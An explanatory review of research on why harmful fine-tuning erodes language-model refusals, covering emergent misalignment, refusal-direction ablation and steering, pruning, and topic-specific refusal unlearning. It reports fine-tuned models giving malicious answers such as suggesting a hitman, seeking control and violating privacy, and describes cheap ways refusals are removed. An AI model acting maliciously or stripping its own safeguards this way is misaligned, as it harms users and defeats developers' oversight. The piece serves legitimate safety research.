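# Does safety training tie forbidden behaviors together so that they fail together?

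## How safety is trained into a model and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose developers have also trained them to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware, help with fraud or instructions for hurting people. Later training can undo this. When someone trains a finished model further on one narrow kind of harmful answer, the model often starts to misbehave in ways that the new training didn't cover. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that safety training taught the model to handle everything forbidden in the same way, so weakening one prohibition weakens the rest. Testing this explanation requires knowing how a model learns to refuse and what tools researchers use to look inside it.

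### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Given the question "How do I pick a lock?", a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions of the same sort. It does not consistently act as an assistant, and nobody has yet trained it to refuse requests.

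All later training is post-training. Most developers keep their recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models for every stage of its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and that a further phase of 100 billion tokens deliberately mixed in instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. So even a base model may have seen a fair amount of assistant-style text, which complicates treating base models as the untouched "before" state.

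Post-training usually has three stages. One is instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, defines as training on pairs of a prompt and a good response. The model still learns to predict the next token. At this stage, it first trains on example refusals to imitate. About 110,000 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts in the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, or 5%, come from three safety datasets.

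Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Instruct used 260,000 prompts at this stage, about 10% of which were safety prompts. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a very small model, so the training at this stage largely favors general quality.

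In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences or, in many newer recipes, from a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether a math answer is correct. The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Instruct covered general chat, math and code.

Because the intermediate Olmo models are public, outsiders can watch the refusals arrive. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version at each stage and had another language model judge whether the answer gave substantive help. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 such requests in 44 categories, they found these shares of unsafe answers:

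| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe answers, judge used by Latif and colleagues | Requests fulfilled, SORRY-Bench's own judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 55.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| After preference optimization | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 24.1% |

Nearly all of the change happens during instruction tuning, and preference optimization then reverses some of it. The reversal is small by the first judge and may partly reflect variation between runs, since a second run of the same instruction-tuned model scored 3.9% instead of 3.0%. But the second judge also shows a clear rise. Scores differ so much between judges that they can only be compared within a column.

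The judge counts anything short of real assistance as safe, and a base model can fail to assist by wandering off the subject. So the base model's 39% does not mean that it refused the other 61% of the time.

### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model is post-trained to be a useful assistant, without the part that teaches it to refuse. Developers want such models for testing, since testers cannot measure how much a model could help someone who works with pathogens if it declines every question about them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several helpful-only snapshots among the versions evaluated, and describes them as models with the safeguards and harmlessness training removed. "Removed" could mean that the developer left refusal training out, or that it trained the model to refuse and then trained the refusals away. In the second case, the model could still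 carry traces of what it once learned.

Neither a base model nor a helpful-only model has working refusals, but the helpful-only model has learned to treat a prompt as a request and carry it out, so it will usually be more compliant. Olmo 3 offers a rough illustration, because its developers also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, using several kinds of task, none of them labeled as safety. In tests by Latif and colleagues, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 55.7% for the version trained on a general mix. However, the rate was only 10.3% for the version trained on precise instruction following, and nobody has explained why.

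Ideally, a safety-trained model differs from its helpful-only version only in refusal and harmlessness training, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. Its base model lacks all of post-training, including the chat format, the assistant role and the polite tone, so any part of post-training could cause a difference between those two models.

### How a few examples undo refusals

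Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model on harmful answers, or on answers to requests that it would have refused. The practice became easy in 2023, when Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models and OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful exchanges, then tested both on 330 other harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for under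 20 cents. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took five updates of its weights, and to 80.3% with fifty. Llama's developers had trained it to refuse using instruction tuning and repeated rounds of reinforcement learning on safety data. The team concluded that this kind of safety training changes a model only superficially.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ten examples with no harmful content, which only trained the model to present itself as completely obedient, did about as much damage. Ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning also did some damage, though less. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. In both models, this fine-tuning weakened safety more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than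 for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that a skew in either the safety data or the pretraining text might explain the difference, but they could not tell which.

The team drew its ten examples from a general collection of attacks on language models that covered more than one topic, so the experiment doesn't show that training on one narrow harm removes refusals for all the others. It does show that a small amount of training can remove refusals across many categories at once. Developers now plan for this possibility. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, trained a copy to stop refusing and measured how dangerous the result was.

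### Two ways to go wrong

Qi's test measures harmful compliance, in which a user asks for something harmful and the model provides it. Any malice comes from the user. The second outcome, emergent misalignment, occurs when the model gives a malicious or unethical answer to a user who asked for nothing harmful.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that made this effect known, first released in February 2025. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the reply is code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. The team then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting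 as judge, scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, including one that suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

The 20% is an average over questions that the researchers selected, so it is weak evidence of how often such a model would misbehave in daily use. The rate also rose when the questions required answers in the form of code, which is closer to the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) define the misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)" across test questions.

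Two control models did not become misaligned in this way. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with users explicitly asking for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the second control and the misaligned model were trained on identical code, Betley and colleagues suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent that the assistant's replies imply.

They also compared models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests with models fine-tuned on insecure code. The first group complied but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing openly harmful requests while giving vicious answers to innocent ones. A study that measures only compliance with harmful requests, or only broad misalignment, can therefore miss the other.

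### Instruments for looking inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers can test whether the points for one kind of text lie apart from the points for another. The tools below all examine a model as it stands, so they can't show when a structure formed. A structure found in a finished assistant may have formed during pretraining, and researchers can only find out by taking the same measurement on the base model.

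**A direction** is the simplest thing to look for. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average to (4, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

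A difference of averages on its own shows only correlation. It includes anything that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as topic and tone. Refusal is especially hard to isolate because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. The difference of averages therefore cannot separate harmfulness from refusal.

**Projection** removes a direction r from an activation x: x' = x − (x·r)r, where x·r measures how far x extends along r. For x = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), x·r is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7r = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the model stops refusing once researchers do this at every layer, that is evidence that refusal on those prompts needed something that lay along r.

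A behavior can disappear after a direction is removed because the edit broke something else, so this test is weaker evidence than it seems. The direction may also carry other information, and the edited activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. In the example, harmless prompts average 1.4 along r, but projection sets the value to zero. Researchers therefore check whether the model keeps its ordinary abilities. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the largest Llama 3 model they tested, its score fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on a broad knowledge test and from 61.8 to 59.5 on a test of truthfulness. They also measured refusals in two ways, by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by using a classifier to detect harmful content, since a model may drop the apology and still produce nothing dangerous.

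**Steering** adds a direction r to an activation x, giving x' = x + a·r, where a sets the strength. With a = 5, the full distance between the two averages, the harmless activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5), which is the activation of one of the harmful requests. If the model now refuses a harmless request, adding the direction was enough to cause refusal. One of the models that Arditi's team steered refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

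A vector can be sufficient to produce refusal even if the model normally refuses by another route or other vectors would have the same effect. Adding a large enough multiple of the vector can also move activations into regions that no real prompt reaches. The right strength varies widely between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used a = 100 for one model and 2.5 for another. Arditi's team calls its direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Joad and colleagues say that the same two operations test whether a direction is relevant but do not establish that it is the cause.

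**Sparse autoencoders** find many directions at once, without researchers having to choose beforehand what to contrast. An autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 4) can be written as 2 times the first plus 5 times the third. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts on which it is active, so the name is an interpretation, and the evidence at this point is again correlational. To find features tied to refusal, Joad's team compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts that the model refused and on benign prompts that it answered.

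To test necessity, researchers set a feature to zero and rebuild the activation. This can give a different result from projecting out the same direction. Zeroing the third feature turns (5, 4) into (2, 0), while projecting out its direction would have given (1.28, −0.96), because the first feature also points partly that way. Adding a feature's direction tests sufficiency, just as in steering, and a fair control is a random set of features of the same size. The dictionary is specific to the model it was built for, a limit peculiar to this method. Joad's team left one of its three models out of this analysis because it found no public autoencoder for that exact version, and the same problem affects any comparison between a base model and its post-trained version.

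**Pruning** sets chosen weights to zero rather than editing activations directly. Researchers score each weight by how much it contributes to harmful output and how much to ordinary output, then remove those that matter mainly to harmful output. For example, a unit might compute 2u + 3v, where u responds to harmful text and v to ordinary text. On a harmful prompt with u = 4 and v = 0, its output is 8. Setting the weight 2 to zero reduces that output to 0. If ordinary text has u = 0 and v = 4, the unit's output stays at 12, so pruning removes its response to the harmful prompt without affecting ordinary text. If ordinary text also has u = 1, the output drops from 14 to 12, a loss of one seventh.

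A model's separability is how far its harmful output can be reduced before its ordinary abilities suffer. Pruning, which deletes selected weights, can show that a model needs certain weights to produce harmful output, provided that deleting the same number of random weights does not have the same effect. It cannot show that those weights are enough to produce harmful output, or what they encode. A model that no longer writes scam emails after pruning may have lost the relevant knowledge, the tendency to use it, or just the style.

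## Three explanations of why one failure spreads to others

Researchers have three main explanations for why the damage from harmful fine-tuning spreads beyond the training examples. In the bundling view, safety training ties forbidden behaviors together. In the pretraining view, the model had already learned from ordinary text which behaviors go together. In the separate-mechanisms view, several different things break, and many tests don't distinguish between them. The researchers don't use these names, and some of them hold parts of more than one view.

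### The bundling view

1. Refusal training covers requests with little in common, such as requests for malware, for hate speech and for ways to hurt someone. It teaches the model nearly the same reply to all of them.
2. Training tends to find cheap solutions. One internal signal for "not allowed" that leads to a refusal takes fewer changes to the weights than a separate rule for each kind of harm.
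3. A safety-trained model therefore relies on a few shared components to keep forbidden behavior in check.
4. Fine-tuning on one kind of harm weakens those components, and every other prohibition that relies on them weakens too.

The idea that a single switch controls refusal comes largely from Arditi and colleagues, who found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. But a shared refusal signal doesn't fully explain why one failure would spread to others. Fine-tuning a model to write malware could, in principle, stop only malware requests from triggering the signal, and the model would still refuse other harmful requests. The bundling view needs a reason why training would disable the shared signal instead. One plausible reason is that the fine-tuning data usually contains no refusals, so nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse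 other requests.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) look for a shared mechanism in the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers, rather than in the refusal signal. They hypothesize that refusal training reorganizes these weights so that harmful output depends on a small set that ordinary tasks hardly need. They call this mechanistic compression, and write that the separation seems to be "an artifact of alignment training". This might happen because safety training has to make harmful answers less likely while leaving ordinary answers alone, which favors changes to weights that matter only for the harmful ones. If malware and hate speech end up depending on the same few weights, fine-tuning that strengthens those weights for malware also strengthens them for hate speech.

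The April 2026 version of the paper went further, claiming that compression explains emergent misalignment. The current version drops that claim and treats emergent misalignment as a distinct failure with its own small set of shared weights, so the compression argument now mainly concerns harmful compliance. Orgad and colleagues also concede that, without a controlled experiment, they cannot easily separate the effect of alignment training from the effect of more training of any kind.

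*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that the shared part is a few directions in the activations, through which instruction tuning supports safe behavior in many domains at once. Training on insecure code would work against one of these directions and move the model back toward its base version, so that the malicious answers are a return of earlier behavior.

This erosion account makes the falsifiable prediction that the misaligned model will resemble its own base model. It also requires the base model to be fairly malicious, because erosion can only bring back what was there before. If the base model would respond to a complaint about a husband with more such complaints, erosion doesn't explain why the misaligned model suggests a hitman. Because Giordani attributes the shared directions to instruction tuning in general, a helpful-only model could have them too.

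### The pretraining view

1. To predict text well, a model has to represent who is writing or speaking, including that person's aims and habits.
2. In human writing, bad acts cluster in certain characters. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than average to wish people harm in other ways.
3. Post-training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. The other characters remain available.
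4. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because this makes the training examples more probable.
5. Those characters bring the rest of their behavior with them.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, proposed this chain of steps to explain features they had found inside GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a companion article for a wider audience, turns it into a rule of thumb, which is to ask "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on", and then how that person would behave elsewhere.

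*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the view. It treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character the assistant is. Some invented numbers show how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model starts out 99% confident that the assistant is competent and well-meaning, with a 1% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant would write insecure code without a warning 5% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each such example then multiplies the odds of malice by ten. They start at 1 to 99, are about even after two examples, and exceed 10 to 1 after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, so the odds would not change.

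Training a neural network isn't literally this calculation, but the comparison accounts for the control experiment in which Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when users in the training data asked for the insecure code. If bad outputs alone damaged safety, the same code would have caused the same damage whether or not users had asked for it.

Marks and colleagues also cite a case that involved no forbidden behavior. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then gave the number of U.S. states as 38, which was correct in the late 19th century. Refusal training had presumably never linked bird names to the number of states, but old books link them. If the same process produces emergent misalignment, forbidden behaviors can fail together without safety training having linked them.

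Why doesn't the model learn to give bad advice only about medicine? *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research that found the broad solution to be more stable than the narrow one, to fit the training data better, and to have more influence in the pretraining distribution. One possible reason for the better fit is how training measures error. The usual penalty for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the answer in the training data. Suppose a broad rule, "give bad advice", assigns 0.9 to every bad medical answer. Its average penalty is 0.105. A narrow rule, "give bad advice if the question is medical", assigns 0.95 to 97% of the answers, but misclassifies the other 3% as non-medical and assigns them 0.01. Its average penalty is 0.97 × 0.051 + 0.03 × 4.605, or about 0.188. The narrow rule does worse even though it assigns a higher probability on average,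 because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large.

This reasoning favors broad rules in general, so defenders of bundling can use it too. It supports the pretraining view only if the model already had a broad concept of bad behavior before post-training. Betley and colleagues call the cause of emergent misalignment an open question. They hypothesize that the same internal features drive many harmful behaviors, but don't specify when those features form. But they also deny that post-training is required, which leaves pretraining as the obvious source.

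The main weakness of the persona account is that one can invent a character after the fact to fit almost any pattern of behavior. For example, a model that gives dangerous advice but stays polite could be described as playing a polite villain. The account is much more informative when researchers can identify the character in the base model beforehand and predict what it will do. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete an explanation the account is.

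### The separate-mechanisms view

1. Several things go into a harmful answer. The model may or may not register that a request is harmful, may or may not refuse, has some ability to write the harmful text, and may or may not act as if it had bad aims.
2. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.
3. Harmful fine-tuning often disturbs more than one of them, and a single score for "harm" adds the results together.
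4. What looks like one failure spreading may therefore be several failures, each with its own cause and its own reach.

Orgad and colleagues ask whether a language model uses the same weights to write malware as it does to explain why malware is dangerous. They distinguish generating harmful content from refusing it, detecting it and explaining it, and point to earlier work that found refusal and harmfulness encoded in different directions. Joad and colleagues make a finer distinction, asking whether different kinds of refusal have their own mechanisms.

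Behavioral evidence alone gives the view some support. Betley and colleagues infer that lost refusals and emergent misalignment are separate phenomena because training on insecure code and training on compliance had such different effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also calls emergent misalignment "a related but distinct failure mode", and finds that it varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. If every kind of training acted on the same mechanism, we would expect the results to be more alike.

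*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread depends largely on similarity. The closer a test question is to the fine-tuning data in the base model's activations, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tends to be. The paper rejects the ideas that a general misalignment direction carries over between fine-tuned models and that the effect is a change of persona. These claims count against the pretraining view as Wang and Marks state it. But pretraining still has a role, because it shapes the base model's activations and so determines which questions count as close.

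Behaviors can have separate mechanisms and still share some of them. One refusal mechanism could serve every category of harm and still be distinct from the mechanism behind malicious aims. But if proponents of this explanation can add a new mechanism for every new result, it predicts nothing. They have to specify in advance which abilities should survive when another one fails.

The bundling and pretraining views differ on when the link between behaviors formed, while the separate-mechanisms view is about how many links there are, so a mixed answer is possible. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, proposes one. It describes fine-tuning on bad advice as both activating features of bad characters, as the pretraining view holds, and suppressing features of the helpful assistant, which is close to Giordani's erosion. The bad-character features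 appear to drive misalignment, and the helpful-assistant features appear to protect against it.

### Necessary cause or contributing cause

Discussions of the bundling view often conflate two claims. One is that failures would not spread at all without post-training. The other is that post-training increases the spread.

Suppose the same harmful fine-tuning raises the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 10% in a base model and from 0 to 20% in its safety-trained version. The failure then spreads even without safety training, but safety training doubles the spread. If both models reached 20%, safety training would make no difference. If the base model reached 30% and the safety-trained version still reached 20%, safety training would reduce the spread.

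Betley and colleagues conclude from their experiments on a base model that post-training for alignment "is not required for emergent misalignment". They add that these results, together with OpenAI's results on helpful-only models, rule out safety training as the sole cause. One misaligned base model is enough to show that post-training isn't necessary, but not to rule out that it contributes. They suggest, for example, that learning elaborate representations of good and bad behavior might make "certain generalizations more likely". Testing this requires giving base and post-trained models the same fine-tuning and the same test, then comparing how much each model changes.

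Learning to refuse is trivially necessary for losing refusals, since a model that never learned to refuse has none to lose. The useful question is whether fine-tuning also removes refusals in categories it didn't cover. Comparing increases in harmful compliance can mislead because the models start from different levels. The Olmo 3 base model starts at 39% and the finished assistant at about 4%. If harmful fine-tuning brought both to 60%, the base model would have risen by 21 points and the assistant by about 56, although they ended up equally unsafe. The assistant's larger rise would reflect its lower starting point and would not be evidence of bundling.

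If the supposed cause is refusal training in particular, rather than post-training as a whole, the helpful-only model is the better comparison. For their helpful-only GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. The model therefore never learned to refuse, so there were no refusals to train away. The comparison still isn't perfectly clean, because rewarding a model for answering everything may also teach it to comply with harmful requests, which goes beyond leaving out the refusals.

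### What each view predicts

Some predictions in this table come directly from the researchers, and others follow from their arguments. For the bundling view, the table uses the weaker claim that post-training contributes to the spread, rather than the stronger claim that it is necessary. If it were necessary, fine-tuning a base model would produce no spread.

| Test | Bundling view | Pretraining view | Separate-mechanisms view |
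|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a base model on one narrow harm | Less spread than in the safety-trained version | Broad misalignment, about as much as in the safety-trained version or more | Uneven spread that differs by behavior and by training data |
| Fine-tune a helpful-only model on one narrow harm | Less spread than in the version trained to refuse | About as much emergent misalignment | Emergent misalignment can rise although there are few refusals left to lose |
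| Remove the refusal direction for one category of harm | Refusals fall in every category | No firm prediction; any grouping of harms should match how text groups them | Refusals may fall widely or narrowly, but the model still registers harm and doesn't turn malicious |
| Prune harmful output before and after alignment | Before, ordinary abilities suffer along with harmful output; after, harmful output falls first | Harmful output is about equally separable before and after | Recognizing, explaining and refusing harm survive the pruning; no firm prediction about before and after |

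The base-model test best distinguishes the bundling view from the pretraining view, provided that the base model has had no safety training, even indirectly. If its pretraining text included many assistant conversations with refusals, some bundling could already have happened, and a defender of the bundling view could use that to explain why the base model became misaligned. That result would be harder to explain under Giordani's version, because a base model without alignment has none to erode.

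Removing one category's refusal direction helps less to distinguish the two views. If refusals fell in every category, refusal training might have built the common signal, or it might have attached a single reply to a concept of harm that the model already had. The base model refuses too rarely for the same test to settle this directly, so researchers would have to look for the concept of harm itself in that model.

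Pruning comes closest to testing compression because it compares how harmful output is organized before and after alignment. A large difference would support the idea that alignment training reorganizes the weights behind harmful output. It wouldn't by itself explain emergent misalignment, because harmful compliance can depend on one small set of weights while the model's bad characters depend on others.

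## How far removing one kind of refusal spreads to others

If safety training ties prohibitions together, a model that loses its refusals on one topic should lose them on others too. Testing this requires removing refusals on only one topic, then measuring refusals on each of the others separately.

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The team removed refusals of cybersecurity requests in some runs and refusals of physical safety requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, in others. It measured refusals on seven topics before and after.

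The main method was refusal unlearning, which makes the model less likely to give its original refusals on the chosen topic. The training data contained no harmful answers. For comparison, the team fine-tuned copies of the models on harmful answers to requests on the same topic.

### What happened to the other topics

The table gives refusal scores, in percent, after unlearning. A higher score means the model more often refused or otherwise avoided a harmful answer.

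| Topic | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | Mistral, safety refusals removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | Qwen, safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71.0 |
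| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Removing Mistral's cybersecurity refusals also removed about a third of its refusals on physical safety, but its bias score fell by only two points. In Qwen, the same intervention did less damage to physical safety and more to sensitive content, which covers nudity, violence and gore.

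Removing safety refusals did far more damage. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 10% and its bias score from 96.5% to 39.5%, but its toxicity score barely moved. Qwen's cybersecurity refusals fell from 93% to 13%, and its bias and toxicity scores both dropped by about 30 points or more. In both models, cybersecurity ended up scoring lower than physical safety, the topic the training targeted. General damage to the models doesn't explain this, since none of them lost as much as two points on a broad knowledge test.

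Fine-tuning on harmful answers produced a similar pattern. In Mistral, training on harmful cybersecurity answers lowered physical-safety refusals to 75%, while training on harmful physical-safety answers lowered cybersecurity refusals to 17% and the bias score to 45%. So refusals can fall across topics whether or not the training data contains harmful answers. This is some evidence against the explanation that the model picks up a bad character from bad examples, although training a model to stop refusing might also suggest a character who will do anything.

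The bias and toxicity figures aren't really refusal rates, because a judge model decided whether each response was biased or toxic and counted everything else as safe. For the other five topics, it decided whether each response was a refusal. One bias question describes a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend and asks which is a religious extremist. The right response is that nobody can tell. A model that has learned to stop deflecting may name one of them, which counts as biased. But a model can presumably respond to a toxic prompt without being toxic, which may partly explain why Mistral's toxicity score held up.

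Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread emergent misalignment, but they test prompts that warrant a refusal or a careful answer. They don't measure whether the model gives malicious answers to ordinary questions, which may be a separate failure.

### Why the damage is lopsided

A single refusal switch could produce this lopsided result. Suppose the model gives each request a refusal score and refuses anything above 5. Cybersecurity requests score 7 and safety requests score 10. Training that lowers every score by 3 ends the cybersecurity refusals and leaves the safety refusals in place. To end the safety refusals, training has to lower every score by at least 5, which ends the cybersecurity refusals too. Mistral's original behavior is consistent with this explanation, since it refused 94% of safety requests but only 67% of cybersecurity requests.

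The privacy results don't fit this account well. Before cybersecurity unlearning, Mistral refused only 28% of privacy requests and Qwen only 32%, so lowering a shared score should have ended some of those refusals. Both rates stayed exactly the same. The refused requests may have been clear-cut cases, far above the threshold, but a simpler reading is that the training changed something specific to cybersecurity, along with something that cybersecurity shares with physical safety. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) likewise concludes that a general harm signal can't fully explain refusal, because category-specific signals also affect it.

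The training data may explain why removing safety refusals had such broad effects. The cybersecurity prompts came from a single benchmark, while the safety prompts came from several public collections, from which GPT-3.5 picked out those about physical safety. The two sets were similar in size, with 620 or 700 refused cybersecurity prompts, depending on the model, and a pool of 637 safety prompts. But the safety prompts, which ranged from how to make a nail bomb to whether to step in front of a truck, were probably much more varied. A model can stop refusing similar prompts through a narrow change, but when the prompts are varied, the easiest change may be to weaken whatever those refusals have in common. Refusals on other topics may also depend on that.

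The safety set may also overlap with the tests more directly. An appendix lists the benchmark Do-Not-Answer among the sources of the safety prompts, and it also supplied the test questions on privacy, medical and legal matters, and sensitive content. Some of the apparent spread to those topics could therefore come from a shared style of question.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that broad data did more damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, they fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter code model on 300 harmful examples each, either about code or about harm in general. The general examples weakened refusals of malicious-code requests more than either of two sets of code examples did, raising harmful compliance to between 92% and 98% on three malicious-code tests. So training on a topic is not always the most effective way to remove refusals about it.

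Mushtaq's team proposes that concepts that overlap inside the model tend to fail together. Before removing any refusals, they ran 200 prompts per topic through Mistral and extracted a main direction for cybersecurity and another for physical safety from an early layer. They calculated the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations for the other topics. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to the activations for the safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped broadly with every other topic.

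That matches the damage fairly well, but it doesn't explain why removing safety refusals left Mistral's toxicity score intact. The evidence also comes from only two interventions and one layer of one model. The overlap could partly reflect how the team assembled the safety set, since a varied set of prompts may produce a direction that resembles many others. The team measured only the finished assistant, so the overlap could have formed during pretraining or refusal training.

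The two interventions are harder to compare in Qwen because the team used different training methods for them. For cybersecurity, it trained a small set of added weights, as it did for both topics in Mistral. When it tried this for Qwen's safety refusals, the model still declined some requests, but in code. Asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" page. The team then trained all of Qwen's weights for the safety intervention, which may account for some of the wider damage.

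The models also differ in which topics lost the most refusals. After safety unlearning, Mistral lost about two thirds of its refusals on privacy and about a quarter on sensitive content. Qwen lost about a fifth on privacy and four fifths on sensitive content. If pretraining text alone determined the links between kinds of harm, we might expect the two models to show more similar losses, but this is weak evidence because the training methods differed.

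### Whether the spread is avoidable

Very little training can reduce a model's refusals across many topics. Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single prompt made 15 language models more permissive, including in many categories of harm that the training had not covered. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that even training a model on harmless answers to harmless requests it tends to refuse can increase its compliance with harmful ones. Because nothing in the training protected the other refusals, these results don't show that a model is unable to keep them.

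Mushtaq's team tested whether it could protect refusals on the other topics by adding examples of them, along with ordinary harmless exchanges, to the training that removed safety refusals. With unlearning, this worked only partly. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered from 10% to 69.5%, slightly above their original level, but its bias score reached only 56.5%. Qwen's cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55%, well short of the original 93%.

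The same addition worked better with harmful fine-tuning, as these refusal scores show:

| Topic | Mistral, original | Mistral, harmful safety answers | Mistral, with refusals added | Qwen, original | Qwen, harmful safety answers | Qwen, with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 94.0 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 98.0 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 17.0 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |
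| Bias | 96.5 | 45.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 34.5 | 85.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 93.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 62.0 | 85.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 30.2 | 53.1 | 41.7 | 21.9 | 44.8 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 12.0 | 35.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 24.6 |

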